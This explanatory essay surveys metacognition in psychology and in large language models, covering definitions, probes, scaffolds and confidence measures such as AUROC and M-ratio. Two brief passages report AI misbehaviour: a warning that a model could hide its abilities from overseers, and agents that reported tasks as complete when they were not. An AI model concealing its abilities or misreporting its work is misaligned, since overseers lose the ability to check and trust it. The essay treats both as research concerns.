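# Metacognition in large language models: what a working definition must cover

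## What psychologists mean by metacognition

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. A reader who notices that they haven't understood a paragraph and rereads it is doing both. Psychologists have studied metacognition in experiments since the 1960s, mostly through memory and learning. Since about 2023, computer scientists have also used the word for large language models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no clear definition of it in that literature. Much of the vocabulary comes from two psychological accounts, one by John Flavell and the other by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens.

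### Flavell's four components

The developmental psychologist Flavell set out his account of metacognition in 1979, and it prompted a large body of work on children. According to Koriat and Helstrup's *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007), that work supports the idea that children's memory improves partly because they learn how memory works and how to manage it.

The account has four parts, which affect one another. Metacognitive knowledge is what a person believes about themselves as a learner ("I forget names"), about mental tasks (a story is easier to remember than a list of unrelated words) and about which strategies work. Metacognitive experiences happen during a task, such as the feeling that a passage is too hard or that an answer does not quite fit. The other two parts are goals and the strategies a person uses to reach them. Some strategies advance the task, and others check how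 it is going. The same arithmetic can serve either purpose, as when a person adds up a column of figures to get the total and then adds it up again to check.

Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, rewrote Flavell's account as an algorithm, which makes the order of events explicit. The task and goal bring relevant knowledge to mind. The person feels how hard the task is, chooses a strategy based on that feeling and knowledge, and carries it out. The result prompts new feelings about how well it went, which lead the person to check whether the result is plausible and coherent. What the person learns can add to, delete from or revise their metacognitive knowledge, and the cycle starts again.

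The exercise also exposed gaps in Flavell's account. Flavell did not specify where a feeling of difficulty is held while a strategy runs, or how a person keeps track of feelings over several cycles, so the account cannot represent a decision to give up after a string of failures. It also does not explain how a failed strategy changes what the person believes about that strategy. The account works better as a list of what metacognition includes than as a description of how it works.

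### Nelson and Narens: two levels and two flows

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) tried to supply a mechanism. They split cognition into two levels. The object level is the processing that does the task, such as reading, memorising or searching memory for a name. The meta level is the processing that tracks and adjusts the object level. In monitoring, the meta level receives information about the object level. In control, the meta level uses that information to change what the object level does, by starting a process, continuing it or stopping it. Nelson and Narens compare these two flows to the two ends of a telephone handset. A person learns nothing about the listener by speaking into a handset. Control by itself likewise yields no information about the object level, so a system that regulates itself also needs monitoring.

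Their third requirement is that the meta level contain a model of the object level, which is a running representation of where the task stands and where it is heading. The object level has no model of the meta level. They rely on a 1970 demonstration by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that a system needs a model of a changing process to steer it from its present state to a goal state.

Nelson and Narens also described arrangements that fall short of metacognition. One mechanism sends commands but gets no feedback, so it has control without monitoring. Another collects information about a system but cannot change it. In a third case, two department heads discuss their departments as equals, so neither is at a meta level relative to the other.

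Nelson and Narens define the levels in their model by the direction in which information flows. Koriat and Helstrup concede that it is often hard to say which level a process belongs to, and that the same type of process can help carry out a task on one occasion and supervise it on another. Psychologists also disagree about whether monitoring that runs automatically, outside awareness, should count as metacognition, and Nelson and Narens's definition does not settle the question.

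### A student decides whether to study a page again

Nelson and Narens, like Koriat and Helstrup, explain the loop with the example of a student preparing for an exam. Suppose the exam is on Friday. The student first decides how well she needs to know the material, then sets a somewhat higher target because she expects to forget some of it by Friday. Nelson and Narens call this target the norm of study. She reads a page, which is object-level work. Then she monitors her learning by estimating how likely she is to recall the page on Friday, which psychologists call a judgment of learning. If her target is 90% and her judgment is 60%, she exercises control by giving the page more time, perhaps with a different strategy, such as covering the text and reciting it. She judges again, and moves on once her judgment reaches the target.

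The loop can run as described and still fail, because the student stops studying when she judges that she knows the material, and she may be wrong. In an experiment that Nelson ran with R. Jacob Leonesio, participants were told to study each item until they were sure they would get it right on the test. They recalled 49% of the items. Timing may be part of the problem, since a student who judges a page the moment she finishes it may be monitoring what is still in her short-term memory, which will be gone by the test. Nelson and Narens report preliminary results in which judgments made after a short delay predicted later recall better than immediate ones.

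Control depends on more than monitoring. Learners usually spend longest on the items they judge hardest, but Koriat and Helstrup describe studies in which people turned to the easier ones when time was short or the target was low. In the second experiment of *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions*, Schulz, Bröder and colleagues (2026) had participants study 60 words that varied in font and in how common they were. Half the participants rated how well they would remember each word, and the other half chose words to study again. Both features affected the choices less than they affected the ratings. Some people chose the kinds of words that tend to get low ratings, while others chose the kinds that tend to get high ones. Correct judgments therefore do not guarantee sensible decisions, and a researcher cannot infer one from the other.

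Judgments of learning are one of several kinds of metacognitive judgment. A student can also estimate how hard something will be to learn before she starts, sense that she knows a name she cannot recall (the feeling of knowing), or rate her confidence in an answer she has just given. Estimates of difficulty and feelings of knowing correlate only weakly with each other and with judgments of learning, so a person's skill at one kind of judgment does little to predict their skill at the others.

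All this research depends on what people say about themselves, and early twentieth-century psychology had gone badly wrong by taking such reports at face value. Nelson and Narens instead treat these reports as data to explain. They compare this to the way a specialist in optics studies a telescope to find where it distorts, whereas an astronomer may look through it and trust the view. They add that even a distorted report matters, because the person may act on the same distorted information.

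### Cues in place of direct inspection

According to the simplest theory, which psychologists call direct access, studying a page leaves a trace in the student's memory, and she gets her 60% by sensing the strength of that trace directly. That would be enough to explain her accuracy, because the strength of the trace also affects her later recall.

Asher Koriat argued against this view in a series of papers. In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) examines the feeling of knowing, which earlier researchers had explained with an internal monitor. He likens this monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which lets a user check that a file exists without opening it. Koriat rejects the monitor and proposes that a person finds out whether an answer is in memory only by searching for it. Even a failed search turns up fragments, such as a first letter or a similar name. The more fragments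 turn up, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling of knowing, whether or not the fragments are correct.

This crude rule works because most of what people recall is right when they are free to leave blanks, so anyone who merely registers that something came to mind will predict their own performance fairly well. To separate whether an answer comes to mind from whether it is correct, Koriat had asked participants to match pairs of English opposites with pairs from unrelated languages, including many items on which people tend to prefer the wrong translation. Higher ratings went with correct answers on items that most people got right, but with errors on items that most people got wrong. In a follow-up, *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat sorted general-knowledge questions by how readily any answer comes to mind, and the feeling of knowing rose with that readiness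 independently of what people could recognise.

Familiarity is another cue. The psychologist Lynne Reder had proposed that people judge by how familiar the question looks, before they search for an answer. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, combined the two accounts, proposing that familiarity acts early and that the amount that comes to mind matters later, if the question was familiar enough to prompt a search.

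In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) divided the cues for judgments of learning into intrinsic cues (how hard the material looks), extrinsic cues (the conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions) and mnemonic cues (internal signals, such as how easily an item comes back). In four experiments with word pairs, the difficulty of a pair affected judgments and recall by similar amounts. Repetition and longer viewing times improved recall more than they raised judgments. Practice made people underconfident overall but better at telling which pairs they would recall, which Koriat attributed to a shift towards mnemonic cues.

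The clearest evidence comes from cases where people's predictions about their memory don't match what they later recall, and Koriat and Helstrup review two. Aaron Benjamin, Robert Bjork and Bennett Schwartz had people answer questions and then predict whether they would later be able to recall those answers unprompted. The faster people answered, the more confident they were that they would recall the answer, and the less likely they were to do so. In the other experiment, participants studied word pairs for a test that would come immediately, after a day or after a week. Recall fell steeply with the delay, but participants' predictions did not change at all. A separate group that only had to estimate how many words learners would recall after each delay came very close to the true figures. The learners evidently judged by how the words felt during study and did not use their knowledge that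 people forget.

Koriat and Helstrup stress that these are exceptions and that people are generally moderately accurate about what they will remember. People also have some advantage over others in predicting their own memory. In experiments that Nelson and Narens report, one person tried to answer general-knowledge questions, then ranked the missed ones by how likely they were to recognise the answer. Two other people, one who had watched the attempt and one who had not, ranked the same questions. The person who had tried to answer predicted better than the one who had not watched. The observer's accuracy fell between theirs and did not differ reliably from either.

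That advantage fits Koriat's account as well as it fits direct access, though it is sometimes taken as evidence for direct access. The fragments that turn up in a search are cues that only the searcher has, so a person can have information that an observer lacks without being able to read the memory trace. This private information is not always the best predictor. In another study from Nelson's group, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, people's own feelings of knowing scored 0.28 at predicting their later performance, while predictions based on how often other people recall each answer scored 0.38.

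### Terms for language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that developers train to predict the next piece of text by adjusting its settings. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In one run of the computation, called a forward pass, the network processes the tokens so far through successive layers and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software selects one of these, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a long answer takes hundreds of forward passes. Whatever the model has already written, including any working before its answer, becomes input to the later passes.

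Activations, which some papers call hidden states, are the numbers a network's layers compute during a forward pass. Psychologists have to infer a memory trace from behaviour, but researchers with access to a model can record its activations directly. They can then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the answer in progress is correct. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

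Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after its initial training on text prediction. They use example conversations, ratings of the model's answers and problems with checkable solutions. This training turns a text predictor into an assistant and also shapes what the assistant writes about itself, so a phrase like "I'm not certain" may be a habit from training that doesn't reflect anything inside the model. Stated confidence is the confidence that a model expresses in words or numbers, such as "80% sure". It can differ from the probability that the forward passes assigned to the answer's tokens.

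An agent is a model combined with software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it act over many steps. The scaffold passes the model's commands to tools such as a web browser, returns the results as new tokens, and can store notes between steps. It can also contain its own checks, such as a second model that reviews each command before it runs.

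## Three things researchers mean by metacognition in language models

Psychologists developed the idea of metacognition for a single thinker. A language model in use usually runs inside a scaffold, and researchers apply the word both to the model and to the scaffold.

Liu and colleagues collected the definitions in circulation. They found that many papers use "metacognition" for a model that looks over its answer and revises it, which matches the psychological meaning only loosely. Other researchers define their terms with more care, but in different ways:

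- Wenjun Li and colleagues, who study when a model should call a tool, define metacognition as the ability to evaluate competence on the basis of internal representations.
- Haolang Lu and colleagues, who study confident false statements by reasoning models, define "metacognitive confidence" as a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true.
- Bo Lv and colleagues define "metacognitive reasoning" as the assessment of whether a language model knows something.
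- Ahsan Bilal and colleagues use "metathinking" for a combination of self-reflection, assessment and control of thinking.
- Brendan Fleig-Goldstein defines "meta-reflection" as the capacity to keep performance up by changing strategy when the constraints of a task change, in cases where the old strategy would make performance worse. The definition requires observable signs of the change as evidence.

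A model can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. Suppose a model can rate its competence accurately from its internal representations but answers every question, however low the rating. It has metacognition as Li defines it. It has no metathinking in Bilal's sense, because it controls nothing, and no meta-reflection in Fleig-Goldstein's, because it never changes strategy. A second model might switch strategies at the right moments only because its developers trained it on thousands of examples of such switches. That model could satisfy Fleig-Goldstein's definition without evaluating its own competence.

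Lu's and Lv's definitions treat errors differently. A model that firmly believes a false claim has high metacognitive confidence in Lu's sense. But nobody can know something false, so under Lv's definition the same model has assessed itself wrongly. Lv's wording also allows a separate program to make the assessment. The survey also mentions a "meta-reasoning" framework by Zeng and colleagues, in which a model is instructed to judge whether a solution is correct, find the faulty step and explain the mistake. That description would also cover a model checking someone else's solution.

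Liu and colleagues adopt a broad view that includes all of these definitions, and they note differences in how authors ground and measure the idea. This is sensible for a survey, but it leaves open what someone is claiming when they say that a model has metacognition.

### A capacity, a component or a technique

Most of what researchers call metacognition in language models falls under one of three uses of the word.

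Some researchers use "metacognition" to mean a model's capacity to track and regulate its own processing. This is the use closest to the psychological one. Researchers who use the word this way are claiming that something inside the model carries information about that processing, and that this information affects what the model writes or does.

Others mean a monitor or controller outside the model's own computation that checks or redirects it. Liu and colleagues describe one for agents that search for information. A fast monitor checks whether the agent's reasoning agrees with the evidence it has found, and if not, a slower one consults records of earlier experience and proposes a correction. Its designers have to show that it catches and fixes errors, but they need not claim that the model knows anything about itself. Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar object that such mechanisms stay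 as their human designers made them, and argue that agents that truly improve themselves will need their own metacognitive learning.

Third, researchers use the word for a prompt or training method modelled on human metacognition. One prompt in the survey states that the model has good metacognition, and the model's expressions of uncertainty then match its underlying uncertainty better. Here the word describes where the idea for the technique came from. The technique can work for reasons unrelated to the psychology, for example because the prompt makes the model write out more of its working.

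One system can fit all three descriptions. A prompt borrowed from psychology may draw on a capacity the model already has, and an external monitor may itself be a language model with such a prompt. But evidence that a system fits one description is not evidence that it fits another.

### One transcript from three systems

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant for the dose of a rarely used drug. The assistant replies that it is unsure and will check, then searches a drug reference and gives the dose it finds. At least three different systems could produce this exchange.

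In **Build A**, the model works alone, with no prompt to check and no help from another component. While it processes the question, its activations form a pattern that tends to accompany its wrong answers. This pattern makes the model more likely to write that it is unsure and to issue a search command.

**Build B uses a probe.** On its own, this model would have stated a dose immediately. Engineers have trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. The probe's score for this question falls below a threshold, so the scaffold inserts the sentence about being unsure and starts the search. Li and colleagues' method for tool use works similarly. Liu and colleagues point out that it relies on outside intervention rather than the model's own judgment, so the method is closer to build B, even though Li's definition describes something like build A.

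**Build C** uses a hidden prompt that tells the model to draft an answer, criticise the draft, rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and look up the dose if the rating is below 60. The model drafts a dose, criticises it, writes a confidence rating of 45, and searches. The scaffold hides these steps, so the nurse sees the same messages as before.

The nurse can't tell these systems apart, and for this one question she doesn't need to. The hospital's engineers do, because each build fails differently. The internal pattern in build A might depend on how unfamiliar the drug's name is, so that the model checks obscure drugs it knows well and misstates the dose of familiar ones. This would be the counterpart of the familiarity cue in human memory. The probe in build B might do badly on drugs because it was trained on general-knowledge questions. In build C, the model might write "75" for nearly every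 drug and so almost never search. To fix these problems, the engineers would have to retrain the model in build A, retrain the probe in build B and rewrite the prompt in build C. If they moved only the model to another product, they would keep build A's checking but lose the checking in builds B and C, which depends on the scaffold.

"I'm not sure" also means something different in each build. It depends on the model's internal state in build A, but in build B the scaffold inserted it when the model was about to answer with no sign of doubt.

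Build C is hard to classify. The rating of 45 might depend on the same kind of internal pattern as in build A, in which case the prompt brought out a self-monitoring capacity. But the rating might instead be based on how vague the draft looked when the model reread it, which any other model could have judged from the same text.

A system with no monitoring could also produce the transcript if it said it was unsure about every drug and looked up every dose. A question about a common painkiller would reveal the difference, because the other three would normally answer it directly. Behavioural tests can therefore distinguish monitoring from a blanket rule fairly easily, but it is much harder for them to show which part of the system does the monitoring.

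### Four definitions from 2026

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list metacognition among ten faculties that they expect a generally intelligent system to need. They wrote the list at Google DeepMind as a basis for comparing AI systems with people. Metacognition, as they define it, has three parts:

- Knowledge: what a system knows about its own limits, how it learns, what its memory contains and how it tends to behave.
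- Monitoring: estimating whether an answer is right, judging how well learning is going, noticing errors, and telling where a piece of information came from.
- Control: correcting errors and choosing how to learn.

Their taxonomy covers what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often keep the inner workings secret, the parts may be hard to separate, and a model alone may perform differently from the product people use. By these standards, builds A, B and C would all get the same credit for the nurse's transcript.

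Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that testing whole systems has drawbacks. A model's score then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test. If a system searches the internet for historical facts, its answers don't measure its memory. Likewise, a correct dose in the nurse's transcript shows mainly that the drug reference was correct. A test of metacognition has to measure which questions the assistant looks up in the reference.

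The knowledge part raises another problem because, as they concede, it may be just a special case of knowledge about the world. An assistant might have learned from its training text that chatbots often make mistakes about rare drugs, and hedge for that reason. It would then know something true about itself without monitoring anything.

Good tests of metacognition are scarce. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post that accompanied the framework, lists metacognition among the five abilities with the largest gap in evaluation. It announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these abilities.

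Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, also apply the term to whole systems, but they set a stricter condition. They define metacognition as the processes by which a system uses information about its own states, outputs and progress to manage what it generates next. They describe it at three levels, loosely based on those of the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level covers what the system should monitor and for what purpose. The algorithmic level covers the procedures for doing so. The ecological level covers the setting, including what users see, how the work is organised and who is accountable for the result.

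At the algorithmic level they write the process as a chain:

*u* → *z* → *a* → *h*

*u* is an intermediate product, *z* is an assessment of it, *a* is an action, and *h* is the state of the system afterwards. In build C, *u* is the draft with its critique and its rating of 45, and *z* is the verdict that the draft is too unreliable to use. A control policy, here the rule about ratings below 60, turns that verdict into *a*, the search. After the search, *h* includes the dose from the reference. In stronger cases the change in *h* lasts, as when an agent saves a note that affects how it handles the next question about that drug.

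Under this definition, monitoring is metacognitive only if its result is available for later evaluation or control. If build C recorded the rating in a log that was never used, Ji and colleagues would not call that metacognition. Burnell and colleagues could still count it as monitoring if the ratings were accurate. Ji and colleagues also consider how people use the system. If the interface hid the assistant's doubts from the nurse, or nobody at the hospital was responsible for the threshold of 60, the procedure could run correctly and still fail in use. In their account, regulation need not happen inside the model. It may be spread across models, tools, users and organisations, and it implies nothing about consciousness.

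A graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, keeps the psychologists' loop of monitoring and control. It discusses the two halves separately because the evidence that models monitor themselves is better than the evidence that they act on the result. In one of its examples, agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Van Duijn and colleagues treat this as a failure of self-monitoring, which designers can address with tests or checks after each action. They conclude that metacognition may arise in the system as a whole rather than within a single model. However, such checks usually examine what the agent has produced, not the model's internal state.

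The widest definition comes from Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*. It covers observable knowledge, monitoring, evaluation, experience, beliefs and regulation of cognition, in individuals, in groups, and in people working with AI. Under this definition, the nurse and her assistant could have metacognition as a pair. Fang and colleagues used language models to classify 15,934 papers on language models from four large AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. Only 482, or 3%, studied metacognition directly. Of these, 474 dealt with monitoring, 275 with regulation and 82 with metacognitive knowledge. The 207 papers with no label for regulation make up 43% of the 482. Their subject would count as metacognition in Ji and colleagues' sense only if something could use the signals they measure.

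None of these four definitions limits metacognition to the model itself, and all of them can cover builds A, B and C. They differ mainly on whether monitoring without control counts as metacognition and how much of the surrounding world counts as part of the system.

### Five questions for a definition

Van Duijn and colleagues ask three questions about each finding: what is being monitored, how do researchers know, and does the result control what happens next? The answers to the first and third questions are similar for builds A and B, since both monitor signs of a likely error and respond with a search. To distinguish the builds, a definition must also specify which part does the monitoring and how the information reaches it, which brings the total to five questions.

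| | Build A (model alone) | Build B (probe) | Build C (prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system monitor? | An internal state that accompanies wrong answers | Activations that accompany wrong answers | A written draft, and perhaps an internal state |
| What does the monitoring? | The model | The probe | The model, on instruction |
| By what route does the information arrive? | Through the model's own computation | The scaffold copies activations to the probe | Draft and critique return to the model as text |
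| What does it change? | The model's wording and its choice to search | The scaffold adds a sentence and starts a search | The rating determines whether the model searches |
| What evidence would show it? | Altering the internal state changes the hedging and the searches | Disconnecting the probe stops the searches | Replacing the rating with 90 stops the search |

How information reaches a model's judgment of itself matters most for claims that the model knows its own internal states. A model that judges itself by its written draft may have no advantage over an outside reader, who can read the same draft. Information that reaches the judgment through the model's activations could give it an advantage.

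Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish evidence from behaviour, representation and mechanism. They illustrate this with experiments on a small model trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. The model predicted legal moves, which is evidence from behaviour. A probe recovered the position of the pieces from the model's activations, which shows that the model represented the board. When researchers edited the board inside the activations, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This is evidence of mechanism because it shows that the model used the representation.

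A claim about build A needs this last kind of evidence. A successful probe is not enough, because a probe also succeeds on build B, where the model does not act on the information the probe finds.

### One broad term or several

Ji and colleagues make the strongest case for a single broad term. They list research labeled metacognition on prompting, retrieval, confidence, activations, tool use, error correction and agent memory, and add similar work published without that label. They consider all of it "fragments of a single scientific problem", namely how a system can govern its own output. A common term helps researchers in these areas find one another's results. It can also reveal missing connections, such as a carefully measured confidence score that triggers no action, or an audit procedure with no signal to start it. Fang and colleagues could not have found the shortage of work on metacognitive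 knowledge without a category broad enough to include it.

The danger is equivocation, in which a word changes meaning partway through an argument. Suppose a hospital reads a study of systems like build B, which finds that metacognition makes AI assistants more reliable. The hospital then buys a model that has "metacognition" in the sense that it writes comments on its own answers, and trusts the model's stated confidence. Both claims about metacognition may be true, but the study gives the hospital no reason to trust this model's stated confidence.

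Discussions of safety run the same risk. Liu and colleagues expect better metacognition to improve safety by reducing overconfidence, but they also warn that a model able to monitor and alter its own activations might hide its abilities from its overseers. The benefit could come from any of the three kinds of metacognition, while the warning applies to models that monitor themselves, since an outside probe gives the model no new way to hide anything. A regulator who wanted to encourage or restrict "metacognition" would have to know which kind was meant.

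The word "metacognition" also makes some findings look more contradictory than they are. Liu and colleagues cite studies that find signs of metacognition in language models and others that find models far from it. In one of the favourable studies, models reported and changed patterns in their own activations. One of the unfavourable studies examined how confident models were while debating. Both results can be correct because they concern different abilities.

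Ji and colleagues are right that the three builds share a problem, which is that each has to turn an uncertain signal into a decision. A threshold that is too low lets wrong doses through, while one that is too high wastes time on needless searches. Research on setting that threshold could help all three. But the builds get their signals from different places, and improving one source may do nothing for the others. The broad term is therefore a useful heading for a body of research but a poor description of a result. Liu and colleagues themselves urge precision and warn against confusing metacognition with simple reflection. A researcher who writes that "a probe on the model's activations triggered the search" tells readers which component to test without using the word "metacognition".

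## Confidence that predicts correctness

The weakest claim researchers make with the word "metacognition" is that a system's confidence tends to be higher when its answer is right than when it is wrong. This claim doesn't specify a mechanism, so a model on its own, a model with a probe attached and a model following a prompt could all satisfy it. It is also the easiest to test, because the test requires only questions with known answers and a confidence score for each answer.

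The score can be the model's stated confidence, the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer, or how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that token probabilities generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

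### Two models that each get 70 questions right

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. Model A states 70% confidence every time. Model B uses two confidence levels:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, states 70% | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Model B, states 95% | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| Model B, states 45% | 10 | 25 | 29% |

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of right answers. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

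ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share right in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in the bin and *N* is the total. Model A has a single bin with no gap, so its error is 0. Model B's error is 0.65 × |0.923 − 0.95| + 0.35 × |0.286 − 0.45|, or about 0.075. Model A looks better by this measure, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A user who discards the answers model B gave 45% confidence keeps 65 answers, 92% of which are right.

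AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every comparison is a tie for model A, and a tie counts as half, so model A scores 0.5. Model B's answers form 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,500 of them, 550 are ties, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 50. Model B therefore scores (1,500 + 275) / 2,100, or about 0.85.

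Calibration error combines the overall level of a model's confidence with how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a model can score perfectly by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The score also depends on how the researcher bins the confidence values. AUROC ignores the overall level of confidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) points out that a model stating 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, even though it is far too confident in its wrong answers.

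### How much of the evidence reaches the confidence rating

AUROC has a less obvious weakness, which is that it tends to rise when the task gets easier. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, explains why. Take a task with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, and that the subject answers "positive" when the evidence passes a cut-off. The quantity *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence from positive sentences and the average from negative ones, in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from the answers:

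*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences the subject labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences it labels positive. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

The evidence used to choose an answer can also guide confidence, which should be high when the evidence is far from the cut-off. A subject with a larger *d′* has more information for both choosing and rating its answers, so its AUROC can be higher than another subject's even if it uses that information less well.

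Meta-*d′* corrects for this. It is the *d′* that an ideal observer, whose ratings use all its evidence, would need to produce the confidence ratings that the researcher observed. Dividing one by the other gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-*d′* / *d′*

An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and a lower value means that they reflect only some of it. A value above 1 suggests that the ratings reflect information that the answers do not.

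Suppose the 100 questions are statements to mark true or false, 50 of each, and each model marks 35 of the true statements and 15 of the false ones as true. Then *d′* is *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.30), or about 1.05. An ideal observer with that *d′* would reach an AUROC of about 0.67. Model B's AUROC of 0.85 would put its M-ratio well above 1, which might happen if it detected its mistakes after answering.

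The M-ratio assumes, among other things, that the evidence follows normal curves of equal width. Recent work also challenges the older view that the M-ratio is independent of *d′* and of a general tendency to be confident.

Servajean and Servajean measured all these quantities in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others. The table gives the M-ratio first and the AUROC second.

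| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.69 / 0.55 |

Between the first two tasks, GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 while its M-ratio barely moved. Its *d′* also fell, from 3.24 to 2.31, so the model had less evidence but used about the same share of it. The two measures can also rank models differently. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral on the second. When the models did the same task, the measures mostly agreed.

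### Questions with more than two possible answers

People rarely ask a language model to choose between two options, and the M-ratio has no clear meaning for other tasks. A correction to a widely cited result shows the problem. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested four small open models on 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from a second set, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score. In an early version of this work, AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models in exactly opposite orders, and Liu and colleagues cite that version as a reason to prefer models with a high M-ratio.

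Cacioli withdrew that comparison in the July 2026 version. Calculating *d′* requires a two-way decision, which an open question doesn't involve. If a researcher substitutes "right" and "wrong" for the two answers, *d′* and meta-*d′* both come from the same table of correctness against confidence. Their ratio must then be near 1, however well confidence predicts correctness. The small differences between models' ratios reflected the shapes of their confidence distributions.

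In its place he used a measure from information theory:

normalised metacognitive information = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness)

*H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence, and *I* is how much the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Model A scores 0 and model B about 0.37. On both of Cacioli's question sets, this measure ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC, so the reversal disappeared.

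The same revision undermined a second of Cacioli's findings, that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. His marking program had often missed right answers inside longer sentences, and it rejected 53% of one wordy model's right answers. With better marking, the rank correlation between accuracy and how informative confidence was weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on the trivia questions and was zero on the other set. Both figures come from only four models, too few for a firm conclusion. Marking errors can distort all these measures, because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence.

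The corrected scores still differ by a factor of two, from 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. This difference affects how much a user gains by keeping only the half of the answers with the highest confidence. Llama's accuracy rises by 26 percentage points, from 48% to 74%, while Gemma's rises by 17, from 63% to 80%.

### Confidence in round numbers

Token probabilities vary smoothly, but the confidence scores that models write down cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated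 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

Dai and Wang then changed the confidence scale. All the models did better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2's M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 0.82 to 0.89. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' ratings clustered towards the top and became less informative. On a scale from 3 to 38, one model gave 21% of its ratings well outside the permitted range.

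Cacioli's objection applies to these M-ratios because Dai and Wang calculated *d′* from confidence and correctness, so the ratios cannot show what share of the available evidence a model used. The 0–20 scale also did better on meta-*d′* alone, which in their version measures how well a single confidence cut-off separates right answers from wrong ones. However, Dai and Wang placed that cut-off at 90% or 95% of the scale, where the numbers the models give most often lie, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of cut-off. Either way, a model's score depends partly on the wording of the request.

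Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. Token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80, while confidence stated on a ten-step verbal scale scored between 0.53 and 0.65. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was right.

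Token probabilities had a less consistent advantage in models that reason in writing first. Stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons, probably because uncertainty builds up over a long text and the probability of one final token captures little of it. Liu and colleagues describe a study of digit puzzles in which long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at telling their right answers from wrong ones.

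### Letting the model withdraw an answer

A researcher can avoid numerical scales by asking the model to keep or withdraw each answer. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, did this with 20 models and 524 questions, in six tasks that covered areas such as learning, attention and social reasoning. His score is the withdraw delta:

withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

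If model B withdrew every answer it had given with 45% confidence, it would withdraw 25 of its 30 wrong answers and 10 of its 70 right ones. Its delta would be 83% − 14%, or 69 percentage points.

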